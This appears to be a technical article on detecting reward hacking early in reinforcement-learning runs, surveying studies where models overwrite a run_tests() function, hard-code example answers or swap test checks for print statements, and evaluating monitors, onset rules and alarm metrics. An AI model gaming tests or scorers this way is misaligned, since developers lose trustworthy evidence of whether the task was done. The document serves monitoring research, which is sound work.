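# Early warning of proxy exploitation during training

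## What has to be detected, and why it can come suddenly

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score rarely captures everything the designers want, and the system sometimes learns to raise it in a way that has little to do with the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or proxy exploitation. A system can train well for a long time and then, within a few dozen training steps, switch almost completely to exploiting the score. Early warning means flagging that change before it happens or while it is still small, when the developer can stop the run, repair the scoring or go back to an earlier version.

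*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), for example, trained small language models on exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The policy is what is being trained, here the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A rollout is one sampled response. By default, each training step samples 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems, scores all 256, and makes the rollouts that scored above their problem's average more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at some step, and a monitor can later sample as many new rollouts from it as the budget allows.

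A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. The prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() that would evaluate the solution, but didn't include it, and the model could write its own. A rollout could therefore get full marks with a broken program and a run_tests() that passed any program. A second version of the task had a narrower loophole. The scorer also accepted any program that passed the few example cases in the prompt, so a model could hard-code those answers.

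The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The true reward measures what the designer wants, which here is a program that solves the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists unit tests among the ordinary proxies of machine learning, along with user ratings and benchmark scores. For real software nobody can compute the true reward exactly, because no finite set of tests covers every input. Researchers therefore use toy tasks, where they can compute it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and gave them both the problem file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True". The true reward is 1 only if the expression equals the original target and uses each number once. Training never used the true reward, which makes it a held-out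 reward, and an unusually good one. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is an exploit by definition.

### Gradual decline and sudden switches

Some proxy exploitation is gradual over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off and then slowly falls. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe a simulated insulin controller whose proxy was the patient's health risk and whose true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger controllers lowered the risk further by giving more insulin, which made treatment more expensive, but their behaviour did not change in kind at any size. In the Atari game Riverraid, where the proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, the true reward first rose and then fell with longer training. A monitor has some time to catch this kind of decline, provided it has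 some measure of the true reward.

In a transition, the policy switches quickly from doing the task to exploiting the proxy. Khalifa and colleagues produced several transitions by fine-tuning models on about 15,600 worked solutions, of which roughly 1.2% cheated, and then starting reinforcement learning. The exploit rate started near zero, but within 100 steps several models had learned to exploit the test file, and the rate peaked at 80 to 90% during training for two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. A loophole does not always lead to a transition, and monitoring should not be designed as if it did. Llama3.1-8B had the same preparation, but its exploit rate stayed near zero throughout. Without the cheating examples, only two of eight models exploited the task at all. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, also reports that Qwen models learned to hack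 very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

The word "transition" can also mean a sudden change in behavior as model size increases. Pan and colleagues report transitions of this kind, which they found by training separate policies of different sizes. Someone watching a single run can't see them, because the model's size is fixed. They matter earlier, when a developer tries a scoring procedure on a small model and hopes the result carries over to a big one. It may not, and even the direction of the change is uncertain, since Rogero reports more hacking in more capable models on some benchmarks and less on at least one. The warnings discussed here concern transitions over training steps.

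### Why a smooth process can look abrupt

Exploits can rise suddenly without a sudden cause, such as a discovery or a change in the policy's goals. Suppose that on the coding task a policy either makes an honest attempt or overwrites a test. Let p be the share of rollouts that exploit, and let Δ be the average extra reward an exploit earns over an honest attempt. On hard problems Δ is large, since most honest attempts fail.

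The simplest rule for how p should change comes from evolutionary game theory. Under the replicator equation, which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, take as their starting point, a behaviour's share grows at a rate equal to the share itself times the gap between its payoff and the average payoff. With two behaviours that gap is (1 − p)Δ, so

dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ.

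The log-odds of the exploit, ln(p / (1 − p)), change at a rate of dp/dt divided by p(1 − p), which equals Δ. If Δ stays constant, the log-odds rise in a straight line. Natural policy gradient, a training rule that corrects for how parameters translate into probabilities, gives the same result in discrete steps. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes each update as multiplying an action's probability by an exponential of its value and then rescaling. The ratio of exploits to honest attempts therefore grows by the same factor every time.

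Say the exploit starts at 0.01% of rollouts and its odds grow tenfold every 25 steps, a speed chosen only for round numbers.

| Training step | Log-odds | Share of rollouts that exploit | Exploits expected in 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.2 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 25 | −6.9 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 50 | −4.6 | 1% | 10 |
| 75 | −2.3 | 9% | 91 |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 125 | 2.3 | 91% | 909 |

An exploit rate that rises from 0.01% to 50% climbs 9.2 units in log-odds, and half of that climb happens below 1%. On an ordinary chart, the rate looks flat for the first 50 steps and then rises steeply over the next 75, although the log-odds increase at a constant speed throughout. At the start, a check of 1,000 rollouts finds 0.1 exploits on average, so about nine in ten such checks find none. Even a check of 10,000 rollouts would miss the exploit more than a third of the time. Because the log-odds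 follow a straight line, reliable measurements of the rate at 0.1% and again at 1% would be enough to predict when it would reach 50%, but rates that small are hard to measure.

Ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to what developers use, makes the rise more sudden than the replicator equation does. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that its equation resembles but does not match the replicator equation. Hennes and colleagues trace the difference to an extra factor, the action's own probability, which scales each update, so rare actions gain very slowly. With two behaviours, the log-odds rise at 2p(1 − p)Δ instead of Δ, which is 2,500 times slower at 0.01% than at 50%. About 99% of the time taken to rise from 0.01% to 50% is spent below 1%. The climb from 10% to 50% takes a little over a thousandth of the total time, compared with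 about a quarter under the replicator equation. With more than two actions, the wait can be even longer. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that a policy stuck on a poor action can take exponentially long to leave it, because updates from worse actions push it back.

The timing also depends partly on chance in sampling. If a policy exploits the proxy in 0.01% of rollouts and each step samples 256, an exploit appears about once every 39 steps on average. Between those steps, training has no exploit to reward.

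### How far real runs follow the model

All of this is a model rather than a measurement. The closest thing to a direct test is a small experiment in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect. Researchers asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Forgotten", which appeared in 7.81% of stories before training, reached half of them in 11 steps. "Midnight" (1.56%) took 18 steps, "ocean" (0.47%) took 44 and "copper" (0.31%) took 45. "Tuesday" (0.16%) appeared in 47.7% of stories after 100 steps and was still rising.

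The average change in log-odds per step was about 0.22 for "forgotten" and 0.23 for "midnight", which very nearly matches the straight line. It was 0.12 to 0.13 for "ocean" and "copper", and about 0.06 for "Tuesday". So the rare words did start slower, as ordinary policy gradient implies, though by less than the two-behaviour formula predicts. The evidence is thin because there was only one word at each frequency, and the published percentages are all multiples of one in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may rest on a single story.

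The assumption that Δ is constant is the most likely to fail. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to their own tests. From the first step, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of the rewritten tests contained checks that the model's own solution failed. From about step 10, the models drifted back to honest attempts. Around step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements in place of the checks, and this version took over. The pattern held across five random seeds for each model. Extending the trend from step 15 would have suggested that the problem was going away. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could count towards each update, and the second wave came sooner when the limit was tighter. This last result does fit the model, in which the exploit spreads faster when honest work earns less reward.

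The two-behaviour story lumps all honest attempts together, but a correct program earns exactly the same reward as a successful exploit, so Δ between those two is zero. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this case in an idealised model of training that is continuous and free of noise. The exploits' share of the accepted responses can still grow, because updates that favour one kind of response also affect the others. One contribution, called leakage, is positive when the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct ones. The other, hack bias, is never negative, and with everything else fixed it grows in proportion to the exploits' current share. This feedback loop could make a takeover accelerate. Leakage can also be negative and strong enough to reverse the growth.

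The starting rate of exploitation alone is a poor guide to when a policy will switch to exploiting. Across 325 runs, Deng and colleagues found that some policies that exploited more often before training took longer to switch. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts all affected the timing, as did chance, since identical recipes switched at different times. They then built a richer model of the same family, which tracks the log-odds of exploits and correct solutions on each problem and lets a reward on one problem affect the rest. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median step at which half the rollouts would exploit, for eight untried recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error was 11.3%. This is an impressive forecast, but the method needs complete earlier runs on the same pool of problems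 with every exploit already labelled, so it can predict when a known exploit will take over but not an unknown one.

### What a monitor can look at

A monitor can use four kinds of evidence: the policy's behaviour, its rewards, the fluctuations of logged quantities over time, and the network's internals.

Behaviour is the most direct sign of an exploit. Anyone who reads the rollout can see an overwritten run_tests() in the text. But the sampling problem is also most severe for behaviour, and the reader has to recognise an exploit on sight.

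Training already logs the reward at every step, so tracking it requires no extra measurement, but it rises whether the policy is learning to program or learning to cheat. Moya and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about the whole training record, including prompts, responses, scores, and even parameters and gradients. The record has the same statistical distribution whether every accepted response is correct or some are exploits, so no alarm that uses the record alone can tell the two cases apart. The theorem allows any notion of correctness that the scorer does not contradict. This is a broad allowance, and a monitor that already knows that overwriting tests is cheating can do better. That knowledge comes from outside the record, as does the information from hidden tests and human audits.

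Fluctuations are a more speculative source of warning. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a switch, and a monitor can look for this in a training curve's fluctuations around its trend. The two-behaviour model gives a reason to doubt this signal, because when Δ is above zero, the honest policy is unstable from step zero and does not become more unstable just before the visible rise. The signal would make more sense where Δ starts negative and crosses zero during the run, for instance because honest attempts stop earning reward.

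Internals are the network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a rollout. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone takes an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the differences in activations to get a "shortcut" direction. Scoring coding rollouts along that direction separated exploits from the rest with an AUROC of 97.0%, meaning that a random exploit outscored a random non-exploit 97% of the time. Directions for unrelated traits such as verbosity managed 51 to 57%, close to guessing. The sentence pairs supply the outside knowledge in this method. The average score rose along with the exploit rate and not visibly ahead of it, so this is good evidence that the method can detect exploits under way, but not yet that it can forecast them.

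## Decide what counts as the onset and how to score a warning

Any claim of early warning depends on which training step counts as the onset, and the choice can turn an early warning into a late one. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests and kept the complete set as a held-out reward. At each checkpoint they also questioned the model about a fixed collection of exploits. Their warning score is the share of these exploits for which the model's answers identified the program as wrong, predicted that the tests would accept it, and named the loophole. Averaged over runs, the score passed 0.35 near step 124. Whether that was early depends on the rule:

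| Rule for the onset | Onset | Warning at step 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs passing the complete tests peaks | about step 100 | 24 steps late |
| At least 25% of rollouts exploit, at two evaluations running | about step 164 | 40 steps early |
| At least half of rollouts exploit | after step 180 | more than 56 steps early |

Beigi and colleagues use the 25% rule and report a lead of about 40 steps. That figure is correct under their definition, but the policy was already getting worse at the real task by step 124. Its pass rate on the complete tests eventually fell from 49% to 12%.

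### Rules for placing the onset

The simplest rule defines the onset as the step when the share of rollouts that exploit the proxy passes a set threshold. A higher threshold gives the same alarm a longer lead time. In the earlier example of odds growing tenfold every 25 steps, the exploit's share passed 1% at step 50 and 50% at step 100. An alarm that goes off at 1% has a lead time of 50 steps if the onset threshold is 50%, and no lead time if it is 1%.

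The onset also depends on whether one crossing is enough. In a batch of 256 independent rollouts, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. But in the SimHack experiments on coding exercises, Deng and colleagues usually drew those 256 rollouts from only 16 problems. If all the attempts at each problem had the same outcome, the standard error would be 12.5 points, and a batch that happened to contain easily exploited problems could cross the threshold by chance. Requiring two consecutive crossings makes this less likely but delays the onset.

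Any such share depends on what counts as an exploit. Where the model could write its own run_tests(), Deng and colleagues also counted rollouts that solved the problem correctly but included a test function that would accept a trivial placeholder. A rule based on high proxy reward and low true reward would classify those rollouts as honest. The label was much stricter for the loophole that let models hard-code the example answers. A program counted only if it passed every example and failed every other test, which excluded partly correct programs that happened to fit the examples.

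A joint rule requires two signs at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on scores from a language-model judge and secretly added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response used a chosen shortcut, such as praising itself. They place the onset at the first step where the average gap between the scores with and without the bonus passes one threshold and the share of top-scoring responses that use the shortcut passes another. The second condition helps because a gap alone doesn't show how the policy is earning the bonus, and the first helps because some shortcuts, such as a favoured word, also turn up in ordinary responses. The onset still depends on the thresholds chosen. In one run, it moved from step 301 to step 443 across twelve reasonable pairs. The two signs also overlap heavily in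 this setup, because each response gets a bonus of either 0 or 0.5, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of responses got the bonus. Outside a testbed, people monitoring a run rarely have a clean score or know the shortcut in advance.

The third approach places the onset where the proxy reward and judged quality diverge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, with a cheap language model checking each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another developer graded responses to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%.

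Yang and colleagues deliberately put no weight on the size of the gap, which was already 29 points early in training. A judge that is always too generous shifts its whole curve by a constant, which cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the argument fails if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy changes, so they also looked at which criteria the weaker judge wrongly marked as met, and found signs of template-like answers. The rule needs no list of known exploits, which is a big advantage, but here it can only place the onset to within the 20 steps between evaluations.

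Some runs have no point at which the proxy and true quality begin to diverge. In the simplest case, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are wrong everywhere, but it ranks every response correctly, so picking the highest-scoring of several responses does no systematic harm. The paper also cites an analysis of selection among responses in which true quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. If training followed the same patterns, a rule based on the quality peak would find no onset when quality rises throughout and would put the onset at step zero when quality falls from the start. A policy could also begin exploiting the proxy on hard problems while still improving on easy ones, and the average would hide the change.

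A developer should fix the rule for onset before looking at the warning signal, then report the lead time under at least one other rule as well. Waiting until half of rollouts exploit the proxy is too late for stopping a run. That threshold is better suited to comparing training recipes, where a clear, easily measured event matters more than catching the first damage.

### Forecasting, early detection and location afterwards

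A forecast uses only the information available at some step to predict an onset after that step. Early detection flags exploitation that has already started, ideally while it is still rare. Retrospective location uses the complete log of a run to find when exploitation began. This helps in choosing a checkpoint to go back to, but it gives no warning.

These are easy to mix up, because a chart drawn after training shows every signal alongside the onset. The difference is whether a monitor could have computed the signal at the time. Beigi and colleagues also measured activations inside the network and found signs related to exploitation as early as step 22. But they built the directions for reading those activations from a checkpoint at step 200, so a monitor could not have used them at step 22 of that run. Directions from one run might still be tested as a forecast on the next. They also call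 their 0.35 threshold descriptive, and report that nearby thresholds give the same ordering. Smoothing can also leak information from the future. Wang and colleagues average each step with the two steps on each side, which is fine for labelling a finished run but delays a live alarm by two steps.

A rule based on a quality peak is particularly hard to present as a forecast, because nobody can identify a peak until the curve has come down. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run after its held-out score falls at two evaluations in a row. Evaluations happen every 15% of the planned run by default, so on a smooth curve the alarm must come more than 15% of the planned run after the peak. The alarm may still save a lot of computing time and preserve a good checkpoint, but it detects a decline that has already started.

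### Scoring the alarms

A developer can score a live monitor by dividing each run into windows of, say, ten steps and calling a window positive if an onset follows within a chosen horizon, perhaps the next 50 steps. Recall is the share of positive windows with an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of negative windows with an alarm. Precision is the share of windows with an alarm that are positive, which is what the developer needs to know when an alarm goes off.

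Precision depends on how common the positive windows are. Suppose 5% of windows precede an onset, and a detector has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. Among 1,000 windows, 50 are positive, and the detector catches 40 of them. It also goes off in 95 of the 950 negative windows. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, a precision of about 30%. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a positive share of b,

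precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If only 1% of windows precede an onset, the same detector's precision drops to 7.5%. In the original example, 80% precision would require a false-positive rate of about 1%. Even at that rate, false alarms would accumulate over a long run because it has many windows.

The results for *EvalStop* show how much these numbers depend on the test. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 98.3%, a recall of 99.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but they simulated the jobs on a computing platform instead of training any models. Among the jobs that learned from human preferences, 60% were exploiters, and all other jobs were healthy, so exploiters made up nearly half of the total. If only 5% of jobs were exploiters, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 78%. The simulated exploiters' scores were also built to rise and then fall,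 which is the pattern the detector looks for.

A crude rule that stopped every human-preference job partway through had 100% recall, 57% precision and the best completion times of all the methods. Its reported false-positive rate was 64.5%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the rate among healthy human-preference jobs. But the rule stops all of those jobs, so that rate should be 100%. The 64.5% figure fits if the denominator also includes the other healthy jobs, which the rule never stops. Adding easy negatives like these makes almost any detector look better. By the same arithmetic, *EvalStop*'s own rate would be about 2.5% among the healthy jobs that could plausibly be confused with exploiters.

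AUROC is the chance that a random positive window scores higher than a random negative one, so it doesn't require an alarm threshold. It doesn't change with the share of positives, so it is useful for comparing signals but can't predict how many alarms will be false. It can also mislead when the windows come from a training run. If scoring stops at the onset, the positive windows are always the last ones, so within a single run the step counter has an AUROC of 100%, as does any signal that rises steadily during training. A fair test compares windows from different runs at the same training step.

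Lead time is the onset step minus the step of the first alarm, so it's negative when the alarm is late. The average lead time should be reported with the number of missed onsets, since leaving out the misses can make a poor detector look quick. It should also be reported with the false-positive rate, because a detector that raises an alarm at step one of every run has the longest possible lead time.

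### SimHack and the timing of 325 runs

The best evidence on how predictable the onset is comes from the dataset behind *SimHack*. Deng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning 325 times on coding exercises, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs cover 33 recipes, each a combination of a starting policy, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. The loophole was the missing run_tests() in 305 runs and the visible examples in the other 20. The dataset has more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours. *SimHack* defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts exploit the loophole, or the last step if a run never reaches that level.

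The starting exploit rate affects when onset comes, but how much the policy can gain from honest work can matter as much. When Prime Intellect changed only which word was secretly rewarded, words that were more common to begin with took over faster. In another set of experiments, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward for "silver" the same and changed how the visible task was scored. The word reached half of responses after 38 steps when the visible score was almost impossible to earn, and after 77 steps when it was attainable and still improving. The first result therefore need not conflict with the finding that a higher starting exploit rate doesn't reliably bring an earlier onset.

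In the *SimHack* runs, the onset tended to come earlier with more rollouts per problem, probably because rare exploits turned up sooner. Starting with the easy problems also led to earlier onsets than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems together at the end, when few correct programs compete with the exploits.

Their forecast comes from a simulator that never runs the language model. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities that a rollout is correct, an exploit or something else. Each simulated step draws rollouts from those probabilities, scores them relative to the other attempts at the same problem, and updates the log-odds for every problem. If Δ is how far training has moved the log-odds of one behaviour on one problem, the basic update is

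g = AΔ + b.

A strengthens or weakens the existing shift, and b adds a new push. Both depend on the rollouts just drawn, including those from other problems. The simulator then smooths g over time, scales it by the learning rate and adds it to Δ. Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the behaviour recorded in the reference runs most likely.

The ten small-model runs behind the 11.3% forecast all used the same recipe. Deng and colleagues also had ten real runs of the larger model for each of the eight target recipes. They repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group as an alternative forecast for the other.

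| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Average loss for the early onset (20th percentile) | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

*SimHack* can beat real runs of the same recipe because five runs give a noisy median, while *SimHack* draws 100 simulated runs from dynamics learned across ten. The 23.5% error therefore reflects the spread between repeated runs more than any flaw in using real ones. That spread also limits what the test can show. When ten runs are split in half, the two medians fall on opposite sides of the overall median, so even a forecast equal to the overall median would miss by roughly half of 23.5%, or about 12%. *SimHack*'s error is already at that level.

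One of the eight recipes, which uses a lower learning rate, has an error of exactly zero for both methods. The most likely explanation is that most of its runs never reached the threshold, so their onsets were all set to the last step. Without this recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, and the comparison barely changes.

The 20th percentile is more relevant to safety, because a fifth of runs switch before it. Its loss penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. On this loss, *SimHack* has almost no advantage on average, and it did worse than the five real runs on three of the eight recipes. It predicts the typical onset better than the early ones.

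The forecasts were still useful for choosing how to order the training problems. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to pick four orderings designed to delay exploitation, then trained with them. On average, the onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orderings, and accuracy before the onset was slightly higher.

All of this happens before the target run begins, but the reference runs, with their exploits already labelled, took about 133 processor-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. To measure the starting policy, Deng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 problems. That is about a million rollouts, roughly as many as twenty default runs of the larger model would generate. This much compute is reasonable for screening many recipes with a known loophole.

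### What the spread between runs means for a live warning

Even a perfect forecast for a recipe leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one run. If onsets were normally distributed, an average difference of 23.5% between two medians of five runs each would imply a standard deviation of roughly 40% for single runs. With a median onset at step 100, about one run in six would switch before step 60. This is a rough estimate because it pools different recipes and the real distributions may be skewed.

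A warning during a run is only worth having if it reduces that uncertainty. With the numbers above, a signal that crossed its threshold at step 60 in every run, whatever the policy was doing, would have a median lead time of 40 steps and come before the onset in about five runs out of six. But it would not reduce the uncertainty about when a given run will switch. A useful signal should cross earlier in the runs that switch earlier. Beigi and colleagues report a 40-step lead, but they measured it on curves averaged over runs, so it can't show this. They also found that their score predicted later exploitation among checkpoints with similar current exploit rates. This is more encouraging, but they did not also match the checkpoints by training step.

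Testing a detector properly takes repeated runs. The number of runs matters far more than the number of windows, because windows from the same run are closely related. If a detector gives timely warnings in eight of ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The test should also include runs that never switch, as when the Llama model stayed honest in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues. Recording the onset of such a run as its last step, as *SimHack* does, would count a false alarm near the end as a successful warning. It is safer to record that no onset occurred by the last step, and to count an alarm as false if its horizon ended before that step.

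## Compare the policy with a trusted one

Developers who can't measure the true reward during training often have a policy whose behaviour they have checked and accept, such as an earlier checkpoint, a hand-written controller or the model before reinforcement learning. They can measure how much the policy in training differs in behaviour from this trusted policy and raise an alarm when the difference gets large. This doesn't require a list of exploits or a second evaluator. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this approach in 2022, after finding that a policy's behaviour could change abruptly in ways that were hard to predict from the earlier trend.

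### The car that stopped merging

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated epidemic, the insulin controller and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights (misweighting). Others replaced a quantity with a different one meant to capture the same idea (an ontological error), or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment (an error of scope). With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as policies became more capable, and in four of those five cases the behaviour changed abruptly.

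The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp. Simulated human drivers fill the highway, and the policy controls cars that have to merge from the ramp. The policy receives the position and speed of each of its cars and of the neighbours in front and behind, and it sets each car's acceleration. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway cars slightly. Larger networks learn to stop on the ramp, so the highway cars never have to brake. The average speed goes up because the highway cars greatly outnumber the ramp cars. To use invented numbers, twenty cars might average 20 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops so that the other nineteen can drive at 22, the average rises to 20.9. But the average commute gets much longer, because the stopped car never arrives.

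In this task the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated, so a correlation check might have exposed the problem. In most of the other tasks the correlation was clearly positive, and policies still exploited the proxy.

### How the detectors work

In the Polynomaly benchmark, a detector must classify finished policies as acceptable or problematic. The detector gets a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not outstanding true reward. One of the researchers labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of the others, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones.

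To score an unknown policy, the detector runs it for 5 rollouts in the traffic tasks or 32 in the epidemic task. At every tenth step in traffic and every step in the epidemic, it records how likely the unknown policy is to take each action and how likely the trusted policy would be to take it in the same situation. The trusted policy never acts during these rollouts. A big difference between the probabilities means the trusted policy would probably have done something else.

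Let P be the unknown policy's action probabilities in some situation, Q the trusted policy's, and M the average of the two. Pan and colleagues use two measures of the difference, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P ln(P / M)

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

The standard Hellinger distance is the square root of this H. In the traffic tasks, an integral replaces the sum because acceleration can take any value.

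Suppose there are only two actions, with probabilities (0.1, 0.9) under the unknown policy and (0.9, 0.1) under the trusted one. M is then (0.5, 0.5), and both KL terms equal 0.1 ln 0.2 + 0.9 ln 1.8. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), out of a possible 0.69. The Hellinger figure is 0.40 out of a possible 1.

The detector then has to combine many such distances into one score. The traffic detector compares the policies at every tenth step of a 270-step rollout, which gives 27 comparisons. If the policies disagree as above at one of them and agree exactly at the other 26, the mean Hellinger distance is only 0.015. The mean is higher, at 0.021, if the policy takes an action 70% of the time at every step where the trusted policy takes it 50% of the time, yet that difference may be harmless. The range, which is the largest distance minus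 the smallest, handles this example better because it is 0.40 for the single reversal and zero for the small steady difference. But the range is also zero for a policy that reverses the trusted policy's choice at every step. And because the detector samples only every tenth step, a deviation that lasts one step has a nine-in-ten chance of being missed.

The comparison also uses situations that the unknown policy has reached and the trusted policy may never have encountered. For example, a trusted policy that always merges might do anything once a car has stopped on the ramp, including staying put. If it did stay put, the two policies would agree at nearly every later step while the car remained stuck.

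### What the benchmark results are worth

The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on each task and the best F-1 that any of them reached. F-1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The bottleneck is a highway that narrows from four lanes to one.

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger | Best F-1 | F-1 from flagging every policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
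| Merging, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merging, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Merging, ontological | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| Epidemic, ontological | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% | 0.923 | 0.632 |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task, and no detector is best on every task. The range did much better than the mean on the epidemic task, where the exploiting policies tightened restrictions before infections were visible. Their difference from the trusted policy may therefore have been concentrated in a few days. A developer would need to know this kind of detail in advance to choose the right detector.

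The last column gives the F-1 from flagging every policy. Recall is then 1 and precision equals the share b of problematic policies, so the F-1 is 2b / (1 + b). In the misweighted merging task this is 0.824, the same as all three detectors scored. In the scope task and the bottleneck, the range detector also does no better than flagging everything. Each detector's F-1 uses the threshold that works best once the labels are known. One available threshold flags everything, so even a useless detector scores at least the value in the last column, and some of the high scores are weak evidence that a detector works.

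The AUROC figures are based on few policies. With 7 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, there are 21 pairs to rank, and an AUROC of 81.0% means ranking 17 of them correctly. Random scores would do at least that well about 9% of the time. They would reach the 88.1% found in the epidemic task only about 1% of the time, but that result is the third best of fifteen.

The labels are also questionable. Two of the tasks involve misweighted traffic rewards. Pan and colleagues wrote two such proxies, one too lenient on acceleration and one too lenient on lane changes, and they list the acceleration proxy as causing no misalignment. Yet they labelled most of the policies in both tasks problematic. The labels compare policies with one another, so a policy can be labelled problematic without exploiting its proxy.

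For someone monitoring a training run, the main limitation is that the benchmark doesn't measure lead time. Its policies are networks of different sizes, judged after training, so it can't show whether the distance would rise before the exploit takes over in a live run. Size is also a confounder. A larger network may differ from a small trusted one just because it is larger, and the larger networks were also the ones that exploited the proxy, so a detector could do well by picking up size. The number of parameters would therefore be a useful baseline.

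### Distance and harm

Training is supposed to change the policy, so successful training also increases its distance from the trusted one. A small change can also be more dangerous than a large one. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving car on a coastal road. Suppose the car makes one decision a second, and the trusted policy swerves towards the cliff one time in a million. A policy that swerves one time in a thousand differs from it by only 0.006 nats of KL divergence per decision, but goes over the edge in 63% of 1,000-second drives. If the trusted policy chooses one of two equally safe speeds 99% of the time, a policy that chooses each speed half the time differs from it by 1.6 nats per decision, about 270 times as much, but is no more dangerous.

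The paper proves a general version of this. For any small distance and any large one, there is an environment where some policy within the small distance from the trusted policy loses almost all of the available true reward, while every optimal policy lies beyond the large distance. No alarm threshold works in such an environment, because any threshold low enough to catch the bad policy also goes off for every policy worth having.

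The problem is worse when the trusted policy is mediocre. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that training penalties that keep a policy close to a weak reference limit how good it can become. If an alarm uses a weak reference, a policy that really improves has to move far from that reference and will look suspicious.

### Comparing where policies go

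Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the situations that policies reach instead of the actions they choose. The car that goes over the cliff changes its action probabilities very little, but it ends up in places the trusted policy never visits. Their measure is the occupancy, roughly the share of time a policy spends in each state s taking each action a, with later steps counting for less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}]

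Here γ is a discount factor just below 1, t counts steps, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A small grid world shows the difference between comparing action probabilities and comparing occupancy. A robot should water tomatoes, but all the tomatoes appear watered from one square, which has a sprinkler. The exploiting policy goes to that square and stays. Its action probabilities are closer to the trusted policy's than those of a better watering policy are. The better policy is closer in occupancy, however, because it spends its time among the tomatoes, as the trusted policy does.

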